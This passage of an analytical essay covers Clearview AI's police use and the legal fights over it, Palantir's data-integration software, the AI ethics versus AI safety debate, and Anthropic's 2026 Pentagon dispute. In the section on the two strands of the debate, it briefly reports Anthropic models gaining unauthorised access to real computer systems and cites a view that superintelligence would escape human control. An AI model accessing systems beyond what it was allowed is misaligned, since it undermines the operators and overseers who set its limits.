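In November 2019 Clearview told police across the country that it had identified a terrorism suspect in seconds. The man had allegedly left rice cookers that looked like bombs in a New York subway station. New York police told BuzzFeed that they had identified him with their own system, using arrest photos. Ton-That then credited "multiple agencies", and later a federal agency that he would not name.

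BuzzFeed presented this as a false marketing claim, and it probably was. But the department that denied it also said it had no institutional relationship with Clearview, and a month later the leak showed that its officers were the heaviest users on the list. Headquarters may not have known what its detectives were doing. The claim is best described as disputed, and the only evidence for it is the company's word.

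Clearview's claim to have helped investigate child abuse has better support. ICE and police in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Raleigh, North Carolina, told BuzzFeed that they had used it in such cases. The software has an advantage over mugshot searches here, because abused children and many first-time offenders are not in mugshot files but may well appear in a relative's online photos. None of the agencies gave figures, so we can't say how many children it helped to find. But a lieutenant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, could not recall any case in which Clearview had been decisive, and said most crime footage was too poor to use.

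### Which bans followed the reporting

The movement to ban police facial recognition began before BuzzFeed's reporting on Clearview. San Francisco passed the first city ban in May 2019. Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda in California and Somerville, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge in Massachusetts followed before BuzzFeed published its first Clearview story. The ACLU, which led many of these campaigns, had relied on its own test of Amazon's software. In January 2020, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using Clearview after he learned that he appeared in one of the company's promotional videos.

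The clearest direct effect was in Los Angeles. BuzzFeed News told the police department that more than 25 of its employees had run nearly 475 Clearview searches, and on November 13, 2020, the department forbade staff to use commercial facial recognition. An assistant chief said the ban followed the reporters' inquiry, according to BuzzFeed News' *Los Angeles Police Just Banned The Use Of Commercial Facial Recognition*.

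The rule was narrow, in that Los Angeles had objected to where Clearview got its pictures but still let officers search faces in a county system. That system held more than 8 million booking photos, and officers had used it about 30,000 times since 2009. JURIST's *Los Angeles Police Commission authorizes oversight for use of facial recognition technology* (2021) reported that the city's police commission then adopted a formal policy in January 2021 limiting which systems and uses were allowed.

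Other direct effects were smaller. Heads of five agencies told BuzzFeed they would pause or ban the use of Clearview. California's justice department blocked the website on staff devices, and Washington's National Guard removed the software from a police training course after learning that an instructor had added it without permission.

Campaigners and politicians also cited the reporting, but this is weaker evidence of influence. In *This is why we need legislation that bans facial recognition* (2020), Fight for the Future used the Los Angeles case to demand a federal ban, which Congress has not passed. The day after the April 2021 investigation was published, the NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate, cited it in support of a state bill to ban biometric surveillance by police, which did not become law. Markey questioned Clearview about foreign sales after BuzzFeed reported on them, but his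 letters did not oblige the company to change anything.

Utah's 2021 law came closer to addressing the problem the reporters had found. It requires a written request for each search, limits searches to felonies and emergencies, and bars state agencies from accepting free trials. The legislature passed it before the April investigation, with help from a state police agency that had tried Clearview and decided against using it.

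Free trials also help explain how officers in Alameda evaded their city's ban. The council passed the ban in December 2019, but police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020. Because the city had no purchase to approve, it had no obvious occasion to notice. Raleigh's police department had the same problem when its officers signed up for new trials after it had banned Clearview. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around bans by asking other departments to run searches for them.

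Legislators have since treated the bans in quite different ways.

| Place | Original restriction | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 2019 ban covering city departments | Apparently still in force |
| California | Three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Vermont | 2020 statewide moratorium on police use | Weakened in 2021 by an exception for child sexual exploitation cases |
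| New Orleans | 2020 ban on police use | Weakened in 2022 to allow searches in violent crime cases |
| Virginia | 2021 ban on most local police use | Replaced in 2022 by a law allowing software that meets an accuracy standard |
| Maine | 2021 law forbidding most government use | Apparently still in force |

Worries about violent crime drove the reversals in New Orleans and Virginia. Virginia's replacement law also shows the weakness of campaigning mainly on error rates, because a vendor can respond with a better algorithm. The ACLU seems to have anticipated this in February 2020, when its *Hey Clearview, Your Misleading PR Campaign* argued that Clearview would end privacy whether or not it was accurate. Vermont's exception is perhaps the easiest to defend, since it covers the use for which agencies had given the most specific support.

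### Clearview in court

Clearview's main legal defence in the United States is free speech. Ton-That compares the product to a search engine and says the First Amendment protects its use of public photos. The ACLU sued in May 2020 under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their biometric data. The ACLU argued that measuring a face to create a unique identifier is conduct the state may regulate, even when the photo is public. An Illinois judge let the case proceed in 2021.

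The parties settled in May 2022, so no appeals court decided the point. Clearview agreed never to sell access to its face database to most private companies nationwide, and not to work with Illinois government agencies, including police, for five years. It also agreed to stop offering officers trials without their employers' approval, the practice BuzzFeed had documented in most detail. The settlement left Clearview's police business in the other 49 states largely unaffected. In a separate class action, a federal judge in 2025 approved a settlement giving the people in Clearview's database a 23 per cent stake in the company.

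Regulators abroad took stronger formal action. *Clearview Ai*, BuzzFeed News' index of the series, describes Australian and British action as following its investigations. That action did come later, but the regulators mainly objected to the scraping, which Hill had exposed. In 2021 Australia's privacy regulator ordered Clearview to stop collecting Australians' images and delete those it had. A tribunal largely upheld the decision in 2023, and Clearview dropped its appeal. The next year the regulator announced that it would take no further action, so the order still stands, but apparently no one is checking compliance.

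Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022, and the two sides have since mostly disputed whether British law applies. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that a tribunal sided with Clearview in October 2023, ruling that its work was not the kind of activity the law covers. In October 2025 a higher tribunal reversed that decision, holding that serving foreign police does not exempt a private company, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The higher tribunal did not decide whether the fine was justified, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) notes.

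Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, which heard it on October 19–21, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, identifies the main issue as whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in Britain. If it does, the appeal fails. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports Clearview's arguments that a face search is not monitoring and that an order to delete data could end its business. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

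Clearview has kept growing throughout. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), Vlačihová treats the company as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law, and concludes that it is going badly. The 60 billion in the headline is about twenty times the size of the gallery Hill described in 2020. Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that by September 2026 Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to find a person's possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates.

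ICE signed a $224,000 contract with Clearview in August 2020. In September 2025, 404 Media reported a new one worth $3.75 million, which covered child exploitation cases and assaults on law enforcement officers, whereas ICE had told BuzzFeed in 2020 that it mainly used the software to investigate child exploitation and other cybercrime. In July 2026, *clearview*, Cushing and Masnick's running coverage at Techdirt, still listed Clearview among ICE's surveillance purchases.

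Agencies also still start using Clearview before the public can see a purchase. In September 2026 the Bureau of Indian Affairs gave notice that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations. Kimery (2026) reported in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau's own records showed the software had already been running there for months.

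## Palantir, military AI and the argument between AI ethics and AI safety

A reporter can learn from contracts and search logs what an agency bought and how often its staff used it, but rarely how the sellers talk about their work. In May 2024 Haskins went to a trade fair in Washington to hear them. The Guardian published her account that month as *'I'm the new Oppenheimer!'*, probably the piece that shows her own opinions most clearly.

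The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, organised the fair, which was the first AI Expo for National Competitiveness. SCSP (2024) had announced Palantir as the lead sponsor.

### What Haskins saw at the expo

The main panel brought together Schmidt, Palantir's chief executive Alex Karp, the CIA's deputy director David Cohen and Mark Milley, a retired general and formerly the most senior US military officer. Haskins reported Karp's claim that protesters against Israel's war in Gaza were really pro-war, and that companies like his were the true peace activists. *U.S. tech industry gathers to organize against China* (Poulson, 2024) gives a longer account of the exchange. Karp called the protesters "an infection inside of our society" and warned that if his side lost the debate, no Western country would be able to deploy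 an army again. Milley said he felt horrible for the innocent people dying in Gaza, but that the United States had also killed many innocent people in Mosul and Raqqa.

Haskins also watched a demonstration of Gaia, a Palantir mapping tool that military staff can use to propose targets. When an employee selected an area, the tool highlighted its hospitals, schools and other civilian sites. A language model could shorten the descriptions of these sites for users without time to read them. Haskins asked whether the software would stop someone from proposing a target in a civilian area. Palantir's staff said it would not, because the user makes that decision. Poulson describes a similar exchange about a system that pairs weapons with targets. When someone asked how it accounted for civilian harm, Palantir's staff took the demonstration off the screen.

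The essay also contains plenty of judgement. Haskins called some attendees outspoken justifiers of war crimes. She wrote that the vast majority of those attending saw war as a matter of money and strategy, while the rest saw it as a matter of death. This was an impression, since she couldn't measure attitudes by walking around an exhibition hall. She also treated Gaia's summaries as a dumbed-down guide to where children sleep. That may be right, but a sales demonstration can't show whether officers rely on the summaries or read the full descriptions.

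A first-person account is good evidence of what people said and did in front of the writer. Readers can check the panel quotations against a video the organisers posted a month later. The answer about civilian targets rests on Haskins's word alone, although The Wire China's *What Happened At America's Own Military-Civil Fusion Fair* (2024), a much drier report, also describes a Palantir employee demonstrating Gaia. Poulson helps confirm the facts but can't be used to check Haskins's account for political bias, since his own headline refers to the "ongoing slaughter of Gazans".

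Her tone invites the charge of bias. A subtitle about a "soul-destroying day" encourages a negative reaction before the article begins. But sympathetic reporters make choices too. Fox News' *Modern warfare being reshaped by AI*, from the following year's expo, described "cutting-edge technology" and featured an exclusive interview with Karp. Haskins's article also reports Palantir's answer about who chooses the targets, which is useful even to a sceptical reader who discounts her adjectives.

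Her next visit was to the June 2025 expo. WIRED reported that a Palantir employee there threatened to call the police on its journalist, who was watching demonstrations at the company's stand. According to the notes to her September interview with Tech Won't Save Us, she had written about Palantir confronting her at a conference.

### What Palantir sells

Two months after that confrontation, Haskins published an article reporting that, contrary to popular belief, Palantir did not collect personal data and keep it in a giant database. The New York Times had reported in May that Palantir would help the White House share data between agencies, and asked whether the result might be a master list of Americans. In June WNYC billed an interview with Haskins, in the station's words rather than hers, as being about a plan for the company to "compile data" on citizens.

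In *What Does Palantir Actually Do?*, published by WIRED in August 2025, Haskins drew on interviews with former employees to explain that Palantir sells software that sits on top of a customer's existing databases. Staff can then search those databases together without rebuilding the old systems. She explained that Palantir is not a data miner, a giant database or a data broker, which is a company that gathers and sells information about people.

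An immigration agency might keep visa files in one system, addresses in another and vehicle records in a third, each with its own way of writing names. Engineers connect the systems, specify which fields refer to people, homes and cars, and link the entries that seem to belong together. An officer who looks up a name can then see all three kinds of record on one screen. The agency may not have collected anything new, but it can now answer questions that used to take days, or that nobody had asked.

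*Reflections on Palantir*, by the former employee nabeelqu, gives a similar account of the product's origins. Palantir sent engineers to customers' offices, where they did tedious data work by hand, and colleagues then built tools to automate it. One tool brought data in, another drew charts and a third made simple web applications. Together they became Foundry, one of the company's main products.

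Haskins's sources had no obvious reason to protect Palantir. One of them, Linda Xia, signed an open letter in May 2025 criticising the company's work for the Trump administration. Michigan Public (2025) noted that only about a dozen former workers signed, a tiny number for a company employing 4,000, but that few former staff ever criticise it in public. People who want a company held to account have a motive to choose the most sinister description of it. Haskins's sources rejected that description, which makes their explanation more credible than the same one from Palantir's press office.

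The correction changes what critics should ask for. A campaign to make Palantir delete a secret database would fail if none exists. Officials decide whether to link tax, health and immigration records, and a law or a court can restrain them. But the article doesn't clear Palantir of responsibility for what the linking makes possible.

### Palantir's defence

Palantir had been saying much the same about itself for years. In a 2020 post, summarised in ArnoldIT's *Palantir Technologies* (2020), it denied being a data company. In its privacy statement, Palantir (2025) says it acts "solely" as a data processor for its customers' personal data, which in privacy law means a firm that handles data on someone else's instructions.

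The company gave a much fuller defence in a March 2026 letter to EFF (Palantir, 2026). It wrote that it was not building a master list of citizens and that nobody had asked it to. It said that each customer's installation was legally and technically separate, that the software kept a permanent log of everything users did, and that Customs and Border Protection was not a customer. It also made the moral argument that policing and defence put security and privacy in tension, and that a company that cares about both should work with the institutions involved instead of avoiding them. Lonsdale, one of the co-founders, goes further in *Why we built Palantir*, calling the company "the most sophisticated privacy engine in the world".

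The part of the letter about ELITE, a tool Palantir supplies to ICE, is the hardest to assess. In January 2026 404 Media reported, partly from a user guide, that ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be correct. Palantir replied that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and that ICE does not use it to look for places where many deportable people live. It added that the data shows officers whether a court has halted someone's removal. The two descriptions are similar, because a map of individuals also shows where they cluster, even if it was designed for another purpose.

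Palantir is convincing about who owns the data and much less so about the safeguards. It says ELITE combines immigration data with some data that other departments share under legal agreements, so separate installations do not stop information from passing between agencies. Logs also help only if someone reads them. Clearview's logs recorded thousands of searches that police chiefs did not know about until BuzzFeed's reporters asked them.

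A company that sells only software can still take part in surveillance. The Intercept (2025) pointed out that the Edward Snowden documents it published in 2017 showed Palantir's software helping the National Security Agency and its allies spy around the world. Palantir also readily takes credit for what its customers do in war. heise online's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain* quotes the company as "very, very proud" of its part in the steps from finding a target to striking it. Palantir can't easily take credit for those results and also treat deportations as entirely its customer's responsibility.

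### What each strand would do about it

Haskins's stories provide examples for an argument that others have made explicitly, that most harm from AI comes from institutions using ordinary and often unreliable tools with too little oversight. Randal Quran Reid's arrest over a Clearview match and the searches that a Chula Vista police captain knew nothing about both fit this argument. If such cases are typical, the remedies are fairly mundane. Agencies should disclose what they use, procurement rules should stop officers from adopting software through free trials, and legislators should ban the worst uses.

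Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made the point about unreliability most directly in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022). They argued that policymakers and even critics tend to assume a system works and then debate whether its use is ethical, when many deployed systems don't work. Military vendors' claims raise the same doubt. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump's Defense Department* reported that Rhombus Power, lead sponsor of the 2025 expo, counted about 25,000 of its system's roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 as accurate. A 78 per cent success rate could be superb or useless depending on what the system was predicting, because some forecasts, such as that a quiet border will stay quiet tomorrow, are usually right.

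People in the AI safety strand can accept all of this and still say it misses their concern. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expects a superintelligent system to escape human control. A procurement rule applies when a public body buys something, and a ban on police use applies when an officer opens the app. Neither covers a company training or testing a model on its own computers. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. None was close to catastrophic, but better purchasing rules for police would not have prevented them.

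In 2023, after thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a well-known reply from the AI ethics side. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks while companies were already exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. The historian Lee Vinsel had earlier coined the word "criti-hype" for a related problem, criticism that repeats a vendor's boasts as warnings. For example, warning that a company's product might end the world also implies that the product is very impressive.

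A more recent version of the argument is about blame. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the reporter Sam Biddle said that ascribing motives to AI lets Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "off the hook". Jason Koebler of 404 Media added that very rich people are driving the technology and that governments can regulate them. This is a good reply to people who talk about AI as if no one controlled it. It works less well against Soares, who wants governments to stop those same people from building superintelligence, since someone who builds a dangerous machine is responsible for it whether or not the machine has motives.

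The claim about diverted attention is partly testable. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is strong evidence about public opinion, but the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their limited time or foundations their limited budgets. Talk of extinction has not been constant either. In March 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described a public that had moved on to using AI for work and planning children's birthday parties.

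Haskins does not appear to have taken a side in this dispute. She seems to have made no public statement on existential risk, on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on the safety claims of the leading AI companies. Her reporting on police contracts does not imply that she considers other dangers imaginary.

### When the technology works

Ethics critics have often doubted that surveillance technology does what its vendors claim. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, thinks this habit has become risky. Ball helped report the Snowden leaks for the Guardian, and recalls that the National Security Agency, which had far more data than it could analyse, struggled to show Congress any successes from its mass collection. London has cameras everywhere, but hardly anyone watches the footage. Ball argues that most criticism of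 mass surveillance therefore assumed it would not work as intended. His example links to one of Haskins's BuzzFeed stories, about Gaggle, software that monitors what schoolchildren write.

Language models can read material that agencies lack the staff to read. In Ball's hypothetical scenario, federal agents match anonymous social media accounts to real names using data they have bought legally. Fake accounts run by AI join the group chats where people organise protests. Facial recognition systems have the protesters' faces before they reach the street. Ball says all the technology exists and is in wide use, so only policy and budgets prevent this. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that people currently enjoy their rights thanks to "the good fortune of incompetence".

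The security writer Bruce Schneier and the law professor Jon Penney describe a slower harm in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They argue that societies change because some people try out unpopular ways of living, and that people who feel watched stop trying. Even an inaccurate system can have this effect if people believe it is accurate.

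Doubt about vendors' claims is still useful here, but critics also have to consider the harm a tool can do when it works as claimed. A false match can put an innocent man in jail, but correct matches can also be dangerous, as when they identify everyone at a protest. Critics who talk only about errors risk repeating what happened in Virginia, where an accuracy standard replaced a ban.

Most of Haskins's reporting remains fairly relevant as the technology improves. She mainly objected to Ring because police had signed secret agreements to promote it, an objection that would apply even if the cameras worked perfectly. The Palantir article concerns software that apparently does what customers want. The points that relied on poor performance, such as the doubts about Clearview's accuracy, are now the least relevant.

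Concern about surveillance that works has also brought the ethics and safety strands closer together. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), published on Schneier on Security, includes bans on facial recognition among its remedies. Such bans are the ethics strand's standard demand, but the article supports them partly because they can slow the technology down, which is normally the safety strand's idea. From the safety side, Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought described a catastrophic risk from AI that follows orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a few people seize power because they would no longer need soldiers and officials to cooperate.

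### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest meeting point so far is a contract dispute. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, insisted that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give up two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he said the company would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person involved.

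Amodei gave nearly opposite reasons for the two restrictions. He objected to autonomous weapons because current models are "simply not reliable enough", which is close to Raji's argument, and to mass surveillance because the models are too capable. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Haskins described the same linking of records at Palantir, but a powerful model does it faster and with less human work.

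Karp, whose company runs language models for the military, said the fear was misplaced. He told Fortune (2026) that the department had no plans to use these products domestically and that there was "never a sense" that it would. He may be right about the plans, but the department could change them without anyone telling the public. Amodei objected to what the contract and the law would permit.

The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company sued. EFF, which had spent months criticising Palantir's work for ICE, joined briefs supporting Anthropic. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. She found that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also held that the label was unlawful retaliation for protected speech. She did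 not decide whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected (Guariglia, 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*).

AI ethics and AI safety agree only narrowly here. Anthropic supports foreign intelligence work, so its first restriction gives little protection to people outside the United States, and Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. Abou-Elias and Hartung (2026), in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine*, blame the danger to humanity on the technology's promoters. Anthropic, which was proud to be the first supplier on the government's classified networks, is unlikely to reassure critics like them.

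Anthropic's restrictions, like Ring's, are private rules that the company could drop. Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains that the ruling leaves the military free to choose another supplier, including one that accepts any lawful use. Amodei seems to agree that such rules are a poor way to protect people. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, he told CBS News on the day of the designation that setting limits on mass surveillance was ultimately a job for Congress.
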